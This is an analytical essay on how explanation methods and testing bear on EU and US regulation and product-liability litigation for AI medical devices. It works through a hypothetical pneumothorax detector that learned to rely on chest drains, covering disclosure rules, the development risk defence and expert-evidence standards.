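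The effect on patients would depend on what the new annex contained. Developers already have to manage risks under the MDR, so the greater danger is that the detailed duties on training data and human oversight would get weaker or arrive late.

### The United States and Britain

Clifford Chance's *AI Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the United States had authorised more than a thousand AI devices by the end of 2025. Most such devices reach the market after the developer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This comparison can miss a defect that both products share. If a new pneumothorax detector and the older one both rely on drains, and both companies test on a similar mix of patients, the new product will look as good as the old one.

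In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA asks developers for test data that are independent of the training data, results for relevant groups of patients, and clear information for users about the model's limits. It treats bias as a tendency to produce systematically wrong results, possibly for only some patients. The final version may differ, so applicants need to check the current text. Even final guidance doesn't bind developers, who may satisfy the law in another way.

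The binding rules are more general. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that requires manufacturers to validate their designs and keep records. Under separate FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024, a developer can describe in advance how it will retrain and retest a model. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application, which should make defects easier to repair.

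Explanation matters more in American law than in European law in one respect, because it can help exempt software from the FDA's device rules. Some software that advises health professionals is exempt if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so the pneumothorax detector isn't exempt, but some risk scores may be. The exemption is based on the assumption that a professional who can see the reasons for a bad recommendation will catch it. The experiments with clinicians give limited support for that assumption, and exempt products don't go through FDA review before sale.

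The AI Act does not apply in Britain, but British companies must follow it when they sell in the EU. Great Britain kept device rules based on older EU directives, which let developers of some diagnostic software certify their own products. The government has announced plans to put more software into higher risk classes, and in June 2025 it introduced stricter rules on monitoring after sale. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

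### "Generally acknowledged state of the art"

Under Article 8 of the AI Act, developers must meet the high-risk requirements, taking into account the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art" in AI. The Act doesn't define the phrase, but medical device developers know it from the MDR and ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. ISO 14971 uses it to mean what people in the field currently accept as good practice, which need not be the most advanced technology. Liability law applies a stricter test of what a developer could have known.

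On this reading, one promising paper does not oblige developers to adopt its method. A developer probably doesn't yet have to search its detector with a sparse autoencoder and a language model, since Fel and colleagues only published their experiment in 2026. External validation and subgroup testing probably are required, because researchers have recommended both for years.

Developers use heat maps widely, but the maps gave mixed results in the experiments with planted defects. A developer that relied on heat maps alone would therefore have a weak case that it had followed good practice.

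Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects the state of the art with proportionality, the principle that a duty should fit the risk. On that view, labelling the drains in the test images is a small burden compared with the danger of a missed pneumothorax.

The AI Act requires technical documentation, including a description of the data, the metrics and the test results, with dated and signed test reports. To show that it met the state of the art, the developer of the drain detector should be able to produce:

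- a dated literature search for known failures of similar systems
- the tests it considered, and its reasons for rejecting any of them
- the metrics and thresholds it chose before testing
- the results at outside hospitals and for each important group, including patients without drains
- any explanation methods it used, and how it checked them on this particular model
- the remaining risks, and the date on which it will review them

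The literature search may matter most. Without it, a developer can't easily explain why it left drains off its list of hazards. The developer also needs to repeat the search, because what counts as good practice will change while the product is on sale.

Technical standards should eventually make these duties more concrete. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing them for the AI Act's main requirements. Once the EU formally recognises a standard, authorities presume that a developer who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and product laws together.

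Developers can use ISO 14971 and IEC 62304, which covers the software life cycle. BS/AAMI 34971, a 2023 guide, applies ISO 14971 to machine learning and discusses biased data and excessive trust in the software. None of the three prescribes an explanation method. This is sensible because each method's reliability varies so much between models, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of the developer and the notified body.

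### Information for users and evidence for auditors

Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) distinguish transparency from explainability in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*. They read transparency in the AI Act broadly, to include technical documentation, the system's capabilities and the information a deployer needs to interpret its output. Explainability is the degree to which a person can understand why a system makes its decisions. A developer can provide a lot of transparency and little explainability, or the reverse.

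Article 13 mostly requires transparency. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to explain its output. A detector that shows only a score can therefore comply if its instructions are good enough. The instructions must also be correct. If they describe a heat map as showing what the detector used, and the map is unfaithful, the developer has arguably given hospitals wrong information.

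*Transparency and Provision of Information*, the appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, gives explanation methods a larger role. It links them to several parts of Article 13, including the duty to help deployers interpret an output. The methods can contribute, but a display that a doctor finds helpful may be of little use for detecting defects.

Hummel and colleagues studied software that predicts how long intensive care patients will stay, to help staff decide who can move to another ward. These staff need to understand one prediction quickly. An auditor wants to know whether predictions for thousands of patients depend on something irrelevant, and those results would only distract someone at the bedside.

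The AI Act also gives hospitals and notified bodies different rights of access. A hospital is entitled to instructions for use, but not to the model's weights. A notified body can get the trained model and its parameters, which many search methods need, but only if this is necessary and other reasonable means of checking have failed. An assessor who sees good test results may therefore never get access, even though a model that relies on a shortcut can also test well.

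Patients have even fewer rights. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, but only for systems on a separate list of high-risk uses. This list includes software that triages emergency patients, but not diagnostic devices in general.

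## Can an explanation prove a defect in court?

The AI Act gives patients little right to an explanation, but a patient who sues may be able to obtain the developer's test results, training records or even access to the model. Experts can apply explanation methods to this material, but the results usually cover only part of what the patient must prove.

Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department with an untreated pneumothorax. The detector raises no alert on her X-ray, and the doctor overlooks the collapsed lung and sends her home. That night her heart stops, and she survives with brain damage. To win a product liability claim against the developer, she generally has to prove a legal defect, damage and a causal link between them. Her medical records show the damage. The defect and the causal link are harder to prove, partly because a doctor also looked at the X-ray.

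### Fitting the explanation to the claim

Fraser, Simcock and Snoswell examined lawsuits of this kind in *AI Opacity and Explainability in Tort Litigation*. They argue that an explanation should fit the specific facts the claimant has to prove, according to Dela Cruz's summary in *Dr Aaron Snoswell and Dr Henry Fraser presenting at ACM FAccT 2022* (2022). These facts differ between claims for negligence, misleading conduct and unsafe products.

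For the woman, the causal link consists of three steps:

1. Without the defect, the detector would have raised an alert.
2. The doctor would have acted on the alert.
3. Earlier treatment would have prevented the brain damage.

A heat map of her X-ray helps little with the first step, because it can't highlight a drain she didn't have. Her expert could instead paste a drain into the X-ray and run the detector again. A jump in the score would show that the detector responds to drains, but not that a detector without this defect would have found her collapsed lung, which may have been very hard to see. A better test is to retrain the detector on data balanced for drains and run it on her X-ray.

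If nobody can do that, group results give an estimate. Suppose the faulty detector catches 20% of untreated patients and a sound one would catch 80%, including everyone the faulty one catches. The sound detector would then have caught this share of the patients whom the faulty one missed:

(0.80 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.75

The detector therefore probably missed her because of the defect. If a sound detector caught only 50% of untreated patients, the share would be 0.375, and the sound detector would probably have missed her too.

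She still has to prove the other two steps. If there was an 80% chance that the doctor would have acted on an alert, and an 80% chance that earlier treatment would have prevented the damage, the probability that all three steps hold is 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.48. That is just short of "more likely than not", the usual standard in American civil cases. Courts don't normally multiply probabilities like this, but the developer's lawyers can challenge each step separately.

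| What the woman has to show | Most useful evidence | What a heat map adds |
|---|---|---|
| The detector is unsafe for untreated patients | Sensitivity with and without drains | Very little |
| It relies on drains | Edited X-rays, or removing the drain concept from the activations | A reason to run these tests |
| This reliance is why it missed her | A retrained detector's result on her X-ray | Very little, since she had no drain |
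| The doctor would have acted on an alert | Testimony, and logs of how staff responded to earlier alerts | Nothing |
| Earlier treatment would have helped | A medical expert's opinion | Nothing |

A claimant may not have to prove that the detector relies on chest drains. A detector that misses most untreated pneumothoraces is arguably unsafe for its purpose, whatever the reason. Proving the reliance mainly helps her answer the objection that patients without drains have smaller lung collapses, which are harder for any detector to pick up.

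In the United States, she may find it easier to sue the doctor or the hospital. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that healthcare providers remain responsible in most states when something goes wrong with an AI tool. The American Medical Association argues that responsibility should fall on whoever can best understand the tool's risks and prevent harm. For a hidden reliance on drains, that would usually be the developer.

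*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors are more likely to lose a malpractice suit if they disagreed with an AI. If that is right, doctors have a legal reason to follow the AI even when they suspect it is wrong.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the European Union

Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the woman might win without any technical explanation. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the previous rules from 1985.

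A product can be legally defective if it lacks either the expected level of safety or the safety that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. That last point arguably applies to a detector meant to catch collapsed lungs in time, although a single miss would prove little because no detector catches every case. A later version that no longer relies on chest drains doesn't by itself make the earlier one defective.

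Article 9 lets the woman ask the court to order disclosure. She first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Her X-ray, the missing alert and the published research on drains might be enough. The developer must then hand over the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. She could ask for:

- the detector's test results for patients with and without drains
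- the share of pneumothorax patients in the training data who had a drain
- the developer's risk analysis
- the software version, alert threshold and score for her own X-ray

The court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, if the cost and effort are proportionate. The developer can also ask for evidence from the claimant.

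Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but allows several presumptions.

| When the presumption applies | What the court presumes | Possible use against the detector's developer |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Legal defect | The developer withholds its results for patients without drains |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Legal defect | The developer never validated the detector on untreated patients, as device law arguably requires |
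| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Legal defect | Unlikely for one missed case, but possible if the software showed another patient's result |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Late treatment is a typical result of a missed pneumothorax |
| Proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Legal defect, causal link or both | Tests of similar detectors suggest a reliance on drains, but this model is too complex for her to prove it |

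The presumption about typical damage could help her most, because once she has established the defect, she would no longer have to prove each step from the missing alert to the brain damage. The doctor's mistake wouldn't reduce the developer's liability to her, because Article 13 rules this out when a defect and a third party's act both cause the damage.

The developer can rebut every presumption. It could show, for example, that a detector trained on balanced data also misses the collapse on her X-ray, or that the doctor never looked at the software. It could also use the development risk defence, which depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect at the time. The developer may then need technical evidence more than the woman does.

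Article 9 covers evidence that the developer already has and doesn't mention new tests. If the developer never compared patients with and without drains, it has no result to disclose. Her lawyers would then probably argue that the developer broke device law by not making the comparison.

### Finding one defect is easier than ruling out all of them

Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues asked what European product safety and liability law would need from explanation methods in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024). They identified two tasks, finding defects and, if possible, ruling them out. The methods are much better suited to finding defects. An incomplete explanation can still expose a defect, and an expert can run an unstable method several times to look for clues. Ruling out defects would require an explanation that faithfully describes the whole model. Fresz and colleagues know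 of no practical method that does this for models that people can't interpret, so they favour inherently interpretable models where feasible.

This difference favours the patient, who has to prove only one relevant defect. A few hundred reassuring heat maps from the developer are very weak evidence against her claim.

Her own expert would also have trouble showing that an explanation is reliable. Fresz and colleagues conclude that most current methods can't guarantee faithfulness and lack good estimates of how likely an explanation is to be right. Agreement between several methods is some evidence of faithfulness, but there is no established way to choose between them when they disagree. The party that produces an explanation can also distort it, for example by choosing the method, settings or images that suit its case.

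For models that people can't interpret directly, Fresz and colleagues recommend combining documentation with several explanation methods. They also want developers to save the results and a record of how they were produced, which would let the other side's expert repeat the work.

### The reliability test in American courts

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not helps the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that this standard of proof entered the rule's text in 2023 because many courts had been leaving questions of reliability to the jury.

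Courts often judge a method's reliability by the factors in the Supreme Court's 1993 Daubert decision. The table applies these factors to a heat map and to a confirmed intervention, which is an experiment that changes the suspected cue and finds the predicted change in the model's output.

| Factor | Heat map | Confirmed intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Can experts test the method, and have they? | Yes, but several methods failed the randomisation check | Yes, because the score might not change as predicted |
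| Peer review and publication | Many studies, with mixed results | Fewer studies, but they include edits of drains and lettering on X-rays |
| Known error rate | Usually none for the model in question | Control edits show how often an irrelevant change has the same effect |
| Standards for using the method | No agreed choice of method or settings | No formal standard, but the expert can write down the prediction and controls in advance |
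| General acceptance | Widely used, but experts dispute that a map proves reliance | Experts accept controlled experiments, but may dispute the quality of the edits |

Suppose the woman's expert adds a drain to 200 X-rays that show an untreated pneumothorax, and the number of alerts rises from 40 to 170. As a control, adding an ECG lead of similar size and brightness raises the number only to 46. The drain raises the alert rate by 65 percentage points, and the lead raises it by 3. A jury can understand this result without knowing how a neural network works.

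The requirement of reliable application is especially hard to meet with heat maps because their reliability varies between models. Studies of Grad-CAM on other models are not enough, so the expert should at least run the randomisation check on the exact model version that processed the woman's X-ray. A radiologist should also confirm that the drains added to the edited images look realistic and that the edits left the collapsed lung unchanged.

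A heat map alone could therefore fail the test, while a well-controlled intervention has a good chance of passing. The expert could still use heat maps to explain why drains were worth testing. Some state courts ask instead whether specialists generally accept the method, which also favours the intervention.

### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 covers experts who rely on AI, but it doesn't clearly apply when a party submits an AI system's output without an expert. The proposed Rule 707 would hold that output to the same standards. Suppose a hospital ran the woman's X-ray through a second AI system to argue that nobody could have seen the collapse. Under the proposed rule, the hospital couldn't avoid questions about that system's reliability by having a technician present the result.

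The rule would matter less for her claim against the developer, because she presents the missing alert as part of what harmed her, not as a reliable opinion about her lungs. Her technical expert also already has to satisfy Rule 702.

The committee redrafted the rule after public comments. Furman reports that the new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the draft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find its reliability unproven, but an expert could overcome this by describing the system's training and showing a low error rate.

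A low error rate can hide a defect like the reliance on drains. The note partly deals with this by telling courts to consider whether the training data represent the relevant population and whether the system has passed tests in similar circumstances. For an untreated patient, the relevant test results would be those for patients without drains.

The rule could not take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee decided in May 2026 not to publish the redraft for comment, and according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee above it sent the proposal back for further study in June. An October symposium was due to consider whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary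 Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were moving towards shelving the project.

### Getting access to the model

An expert can't test a detector without access to it. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) describe how claimants need evidence to justify access but can't get that evidence without access. They found that such barriers often determine whether a case can proceed.

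Their most detailed example is TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence. Courts declined to order disclosure of its source code in 21 of the 24 proceedings where the parties disputed access. A California court considered published descriptions and validation studies sufficient, although the program's developer had produced much of this evidence. A New Jersey court granted access in 2021, noting that the developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies. The defence could also point to a similar program, in which a code audit had found an undocumented design choice that was later shown to make the program overestimate the likelihood of guilt.

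The woman might do better, because American civil cases generally allow broader disclosure than criminal ones. She also needs something other than source code, because whether a neural network relies on drains depends on the weights it has learned.

Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. An expert who can submit images to a system, see its user logs and use enough computing power may learn as much as one who can inspect the model's internals. As with audits outside court, this argument is more convincing when the expert already suspects a specific defect, such as reliance on drains, than when nobody has identified the defect yet.

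The developer may also have updated or withdrawn the model by the time she sues. Tests on a new version don't prove how the old one behaved, so her lawyers should ask early for the exact version and its settings to be preserved. If she sues only the hospital, the developer is not a party to the case, and American courts protect non-parties more than parties from orders to provide access to the model.

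Blackman and Veerapen's review quotes a paper for the view that court experts need data and records more than explanations. On this view, experts should see the model's parameters, training information, validation results, clinical tests and regulatory approvals, and may have to audit the system themselves. They would also examine whether the developer followed industry standards and took reasonable steps to remove defects. The quoted paper also says that explainability will arguably matter in deciding who is liable.

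Records can show that the developer never tested the detector separately on untreated patients, but if nobody ran that test, only a new experiment can show how the detector performs on them.

### Medical AI lawsuits so far

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a heat map or similar explanation can prove a defect in a clinical AI system. Explanation methods have reached court in at least one other dispute, an Australian case that Fraser and colleagues take as their starting point. Fresz and colleagues describe it as one of the first uses of these methods in litigation. The explanations in that case measured the importance of a model's inputs and were produced with varying degrees of access to the model and data.

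The closest medical cases concern TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes two Texas lawsuits in which patients who had strokes allege that the system's AI contributed to their injuries. One suit claims the product was arguably safer before the company added AI. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and the FDA's device reports are not meant to determine causes.

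The manufacturer, Acclarent, announced the AI addition in October 2021, and the first patient had surgery in June 2022 (AI Incident Database, 2026). Acclarent and its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, deny a causal connection. The second patient had surgery in May 2023, according to a separate entry (AI Incident Database, 2026), and the companies deny that any evidence links the AI to the injuries.

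In both cases, any effect the software had on the injury came through the surgeon's actions. In the first case, the patient's lawyers asked the court in January 2025 to order the surgeon, who was not a party, to provide evidence. An expert could test the claim that TruDi was safer without AI more directly than with a heat map. The expert could run the old and new software under the same conditions and measure how far each one's displayed instrument position is from the true position.

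Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor delayed seeking care, allegedly because of ChatGPT's advice, until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* adds that his lawsuit accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and failing to protect users. The saved conversation is probably the most important evidence. A court can read the advice without knowing why the model generated it, and the model's own account of its reasons would be unreliable.

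Companies can also deny that the AI system affected the outcome. Cen and colleagues list Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, an ongoing case against an American health insurer, as one such dispute. Defendants in these disputes may argue that people made the final decision or that staff didn't use the system for the claimant's case. No explanation of the model can settle these arguments, but records of how often staff overruled the system might.

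The first ruling on explanation evidence in a medical case may be some time away. Cen and colleagues found that when court-ordered disclosure revealed clear flaws in an AI system, the parties often settled.

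## When does the law say the developer could have found the defect?

The woman whose collapsed lung the detector missed could prove a legal defect and a causal link and still lose her case. Under the development risk defence in the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a developer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. For an AI system, this defence can depend on which tests and explanation methods existed at the time and what they would have shown.

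### What the developer has to prove

Article 11 of the European Union's directive puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the evidence leaves it unclear whether anyone could have found the defect, the defence fails.

The test is objective, so the developer's own ignorance is irrelevant. The leading ruling is *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), in which the European Court of Justice interpreted a similar defence in the older 1985 directive. The European Commission had sued Britain over a statute that based the defence on what "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to have discovered. The Commission argued that this excused any company that took its industry's usual precautions. The Court dismissed the case, partly because the Commission could not cite any case in which a British court had read the statute that way.

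The Court also explained that the defence is judged against the most advanced knowledge of the time, even if nobody in the industry uses it. The law presumes that the producer has this knowledge, but it must have been accessible to count.

The Court left national judges to decide what "accessible" means. Its Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had said that a European manufacturer could not be expected to know of a study that a researcher in Manchuria had published in Chinese in a local journal. If knowledge was accessible, even a single isolated opinion that a product might be dangerous was enough to defeat the defence. The English High Court's *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001) quotes the Manchurian example, but Mr Justice Burton, who decided the case, suggested that unpublished research kept inside a company was a better example of inaccessible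 knowledge.

Izquierdo Grau points out in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* that machine translation has made it harder to plead ignorance of foreign research. Today, a freely available paper on chest drains in any major language would probably count as research the developer could have found.

The 2024 directive also lengthens the period for which a court considers what people knew. Under the 1985 directive, that is the moment the producer put the product into circulation. The new defence also covers the time the product was within the manufacturer's control, and a developer keeps control for as long as it can supply software updates. Suppose a developer sells the detector in March 2027, researchers publish a way to expose its defect in June 2028, and the detector misses the woman's collapsed lung in January 2029. If the developer could still update the software, the 2028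 paper probably defeats the defence.

The directive joins the two periods with "or", so a developer might argue that it only has to prove the defect was undiscoverable at the time of sale. That reading would make the words about the second period pointless. The text also leaves open whether a method published after the injury counts. It should not count, because the developer could not have used it to prevent the injury.

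Article 11 contains a separate defence for defects that arose after the sale, but it rarely helps a software developer because it does not apply if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control.

### When and where the defence applies

The new rules cover only products released after 8 December 2026. Member states had until 9 December to write them into national law, so no court had applied the new wording in early December. If a state misses the deadline, a patient generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. The woman's lawyers therefore need to check the statute of the country where she sues.

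They also need to check whether that country allows the defence. Article 18 lets a state keep an existing exclusion of the defence if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state can also introduce a new exclusion for specific categories of products if the measure serves the public interest and is proportionate, but it must notify the Commission and wait up to six months for an opinion.

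Under the 1985 directive, Luxembourg and Finland removed the defence altogether, according to the High Court. Izquierdo Grau lists narrower exclusions for medicines and food in Spain, and for blood products and pharmaceuticals in France and Germany. These don't cover a pneumothorax detector. If Finland keeps its rule, a patient harmed by an undiscoverable defect in the detector could win compensation in Helsinki but not in Madrid.

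These differences go back to a disagreement over the draft law. After the drug thalidomide caused severe malformations in thousands of babies, the Commission's 1976 draft made manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects. In 1979, the European Parliament proposed an exemption for such defects. As a compromise, the final text included this defence but let each state remove it.

### Is a learned fault a manufacturing defect?

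Lawyers often distinguish design defects, where the plan for the product is unsafe, from manufacturing defects, where a product departs from the plan. EU law makes no formal distinction, but courts and scholars use the categories. They usually treat software faults as design defects, since copying a program does not introduce new errors.

van Staalduinen (2024), in *European product liability for AI-based clinical decision support systems*, argues that faults learned from data are manufacturing defects. Programmers choose the training data and the procedure, but they don't fully control which patterns the model picks up. A detector that relies on chest drains is therefore not what its developer intended to make, much as a batch of shellfish can carry contamination that nobody put there.

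The label would help the woman because she could challenge the finished model directly. A dispute over design tends to become one about whether the developer followed proper procedures, which brings back the question of fault that product liability is supposed to avoid.

Van Staalduinen argues that a developer who relies on the development risk defence should have to explain in detail why the defect was undiscoverable, given the explanation methods available. This would give developers a reason to keep up with those methods, as long as courts demand enough detail. The chapter discusses the Commission's 2022 draft directive, but the final version kept this defence in almost the same words.

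Van Staalduinen acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with shellfish. Contamination affects only some batches, whereas every copy of the detector relies on drains. In the English blood case, Mr Justice Burton compared the harmful product with others in the same series. Under his approach, the detector is a standard product with a design flaw.

Courts also disagree on whether the defence covers manufacturing defects. In 1995, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that it does not, in a case about a mineral-water bottle that exploded because of an undetectable crack. Mr Justice Burton read that ruling more narrowly. He reasoned that the explosion was not a development risk because people had long known that such bottles could explode. In his view, the defence can cover manufacturing defects too, if the problem was unknown.

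The German rule complicates van Staalduinen's argument. If learned faults are manufacturing defects and the defence does not cover manufacturing defects, the developer is liable regardless of which explanation methods existed. These methods matter only if the court treats the fault as a design defect or applies the defence to both kinds of defect.

### Does it count if the auditor needed a suspicion?

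Some public methods would have exposed the reliance on drains only to someone who already suspected it. TCAV, for example, tests a concept the auditor has named. The directive's test is whether the defect "could be discovered", not whether anyone was likely to discover it, and this wording favours the patient.

The blood case supports her too. The claimants had caught hepatitis C from transfusions given from March 1988 onwards. Doctors knew that some donated blood was infected, but there was no screening test for the virus until 1989. The blood authority argued that it couldn't have known which bags carried the infection. *A and Others v National Blood Authority and another*, a summary by the legal research institute BIICL, explains that the court rejected this defence. A producer who keeps supplying a product with a known risk does so at its own risk, even if it can't tell which items are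 dangerous.

On this reasoning, the developer of a new pneumothorax detector can't use the difficulty of testing for drains as a defence once researchers have published a warning about them. TCAV tests for a concept that someone already suspects, and the warning gives the developer reason to suspect drains. A court in Amsterdam was more lenient in a case about HIV-infected blood, accepting the defence because blood banks could not yet use the newest test for routine screening.

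The answer is less clear if nobody has published a warning. The High Court quotes the legal scholar Whittaker, who gives the example of a drug that nobody could test for a particular effect because nobody had reason to expect it. Whittaker thought the defence should protect the drug's maker. By analogy, a tool that can test for any named cue does not make every cue discoverable, because someone still needs a reason to name the right one.

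Much then depends on how broadly a court describes the risk.

| Description of the risk | When it was known | Effect on the defence |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems behave unpredictably | Before any current product went on sale | Never available |
| Medical image models learn shortcuts | By 2018, from the hospital-tag study | Unavailable for any shortcut in a later product |
| Pneumothorax detectors rely on chest drains | By 2019 | Unavailable for drains, possibly available for other cues |
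| This particular detector relies on drains | When someone tested it | Available unless an existing test would have shown the problem |

Izquierdo Grau comes close to the first description, arguing that unpredictability is an inherent risk of AI products and therefore a known one. This argument is hard to reconcile with the final directive, which excludes software from the defence for defects that arise later but not from the development risk defence. Lawmakers presumably expected some software defects to qualify for the development risk defence.

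The last description has the opposite problem, because it would let a developer ignore published warnings about similar products until someone examined its own product. The German court asked whether the danger of exploding bottles was known, not whether anyone knew about the crack in that particular bottle. This suggests that one of the two middle descriptions is right. The choice between them decides the case of a developer whose model has learned a shortcut that nobody had seen before.

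### False alarms and ordinary tests

A method can also flag the real defect along with many harmless cues. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 possible cues, and its model relies on one of them. If the method detects real reliance 90% of the time and raises a false alarm for 5% of the other cues, it will probably flag the real cue along with about 50 others.

If the developer can cover or edit each flagged cue in a few hundred X-rays and see whether the score changes, it can find the defect within weeks. The developer has a much better argument that it could not have found the defect if no available technique could vary the cues separately, because the real cue then stays hidden among some 50 false alarms. False alarms should therefore support the defence only when no other test could have distinguished them from the real cue.

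The words "scientific and technical knowledge" also cover ordinary tests. If comparing groups of patients, reviewing the cases the system missed or testing at another hospital would have exposed the defect, the defence fails even if every explanation method would have missed it. Explanation methods can therefore affect the defence mainly when ordinary tests don't reveal the defect. An example is a system's reliance on a cue that hospitals don't record and that is equally common wherever the developer tests.

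A developer could try to prove by experiment that its defect was undiscoverable. It could give the original model to ten independent teams without telling them what was wrong, and allow only methods published before the relevant date. If no team found the defect, that would be fairly good evidence, although the true success rate could still be as high as 26% (with 95% confidence). If two teams found it, the defence would probably fail, because a defect can be legally discoverable even if most experts would have missed it.

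The main difficulty is hindsight. Anyone qualified to join such a team in 2026 already knows about chest drains, so the experiment could not show what an expert in 2017 would have thought of. It would work better for a shortcut that has had no publicity.

### Does the defence reward developers who don't look?

Parziale (2025), in *AI-powered Medical Devices and the Development Risk Defense*, warns that the defence may discourage research into a product's faults. The paper's example is a medical device that keeps learning after its sale and starts giving harmful advice. The developer can't escape liability by saying that the fault arose later, because the directive rules this out for software. It can escape only by proving that the device was defective from the start and that nobody could have known. Any study that adds to knowledge of such faults makes this harder to prove, so the developer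 has a reason not to do one.

The objective standard partly addresses this worry. A developer gains nothing by failing to compare patients with and without drains, because the court asks what the available knowledge would have revealed. The developer may even be worse off, since it has no test results to help it meet its burden of proof.

But an objective standard can't take account of knowledge that nobody has produced. Suppose one company owns the only archive of X-rays large enough to reveal a new kind of shortcut. The defence remains available to the company and its competitors for that shortcut until the company studies the archive and publishes the result.

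The company might also study the archive and keep the result secret. On Mr Justice Burton's view of unpublished research, a competitor could then argue that the knowledge was inaccessible, but the company should not be able to, because it had the result in its own files. However, the defence ignores what a producer actually knew, so a determined lawyer might argue that the company's secret result does not count against it.

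The incentive is weaker where outsiders can do the research. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drain problem in a public collection of X-rays, without help from any manufacturer. The incentive is stronger for products that outsiders can't examine, such as the skin-cancer classifiers whose developers refused to share them with auditors.

Parziale suggests that member states could use Article 18 to exclude the defence for medical AI that operates autonomously, and thinks they could meet the public-interest condition fairly easily. Another possibility is liability that does not depend on a defect. Italian law already makes anyone who carries out a dangerous activity liable for any damage it causes, unless they took all adequate measures to prevent it.

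Excluding the defence would remove the reward for ignorance, but developers would then pay for some defects that nobody could have found. The High Court quotes a 1979 opinion of the EU's Economic and Social Committee, which feared that the cost of insuring such risks would hold back innovation. Excluding the defence may have little effect either way if Izquierdo Grau is right that it will rarely succeed while developers control an AI product. This is hard to check because there is little case law on the defence, which Arbour's *Portrait of Development Risk as a Young Defence* contrasts with the large academic literature.

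### Negligence and American design-defect law

The directive leaves other claims under national law open, so the woman could also sue the developer for negligence. She would have to prove that it failed to take reasonable care. Courts weigh the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the difficulty and expense of preventing it. American lawyers often express this as a formula, which comes from a 1947 judgment by Judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

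B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a search for unknown shortcuts costs €200,000, and there is a 10% chance that the detector has a dangerous one, which would cause €5 million of harm. If the search were certain to find the shortcut, it would prevent an expected loss of €500,000, and skipping it would be careless. If the search finds only 30% of such shortcuts, the expected saving falls to €150,000, and skipping it is reasonable.

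The reliability of an explanation method therefore matters more in a negligence case than under the European defence. Under that defence, a method with a 30% chance of finding a defect may be enough to make the defect discoverable, and on the usual reading cost is irrelevant. The two approaches lead to the same result for chest drains, because a radiologist can check 100 X-rays for drains in an hour or two, and a developer that should have known of the problem can hardly justify skipping that check.

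American product liability law also weighs costs and benefits in claims about a product's design. Under the risk-utility test, as van Staalduinen describes it, an unsafe product may not be defective if it is useful enough and safer designs are unavailable or far too expensive. In many states, the claimant must present a reasonable alternative design. The woman's expert could propose the same network trained on data balanced for drains, or one trained to report drains as a separate finding. The expert would need to show that the alternative catches more untreated patients without doing much worse at other tasks.

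Foreseeability usually matters as well. American courts generally expect a manufacturer to have an expert's knowledge of its field and to test its products with reasonable care. A developer that never ran an obvious test can't easily claim that the result was unforeseeable. State laws differ, so the table gives only the usual position.

| Question | European defence | Negligence | American design-defect claim |
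|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove what? | The developer, that the defect was undiscoverable | The patient, that the developer was careless | The patient, often by presenting a safer design |
| Whose knowledge counts? | The most advanced that was accessible to anyone | That of a reasonable developer | That of an expert in the field |
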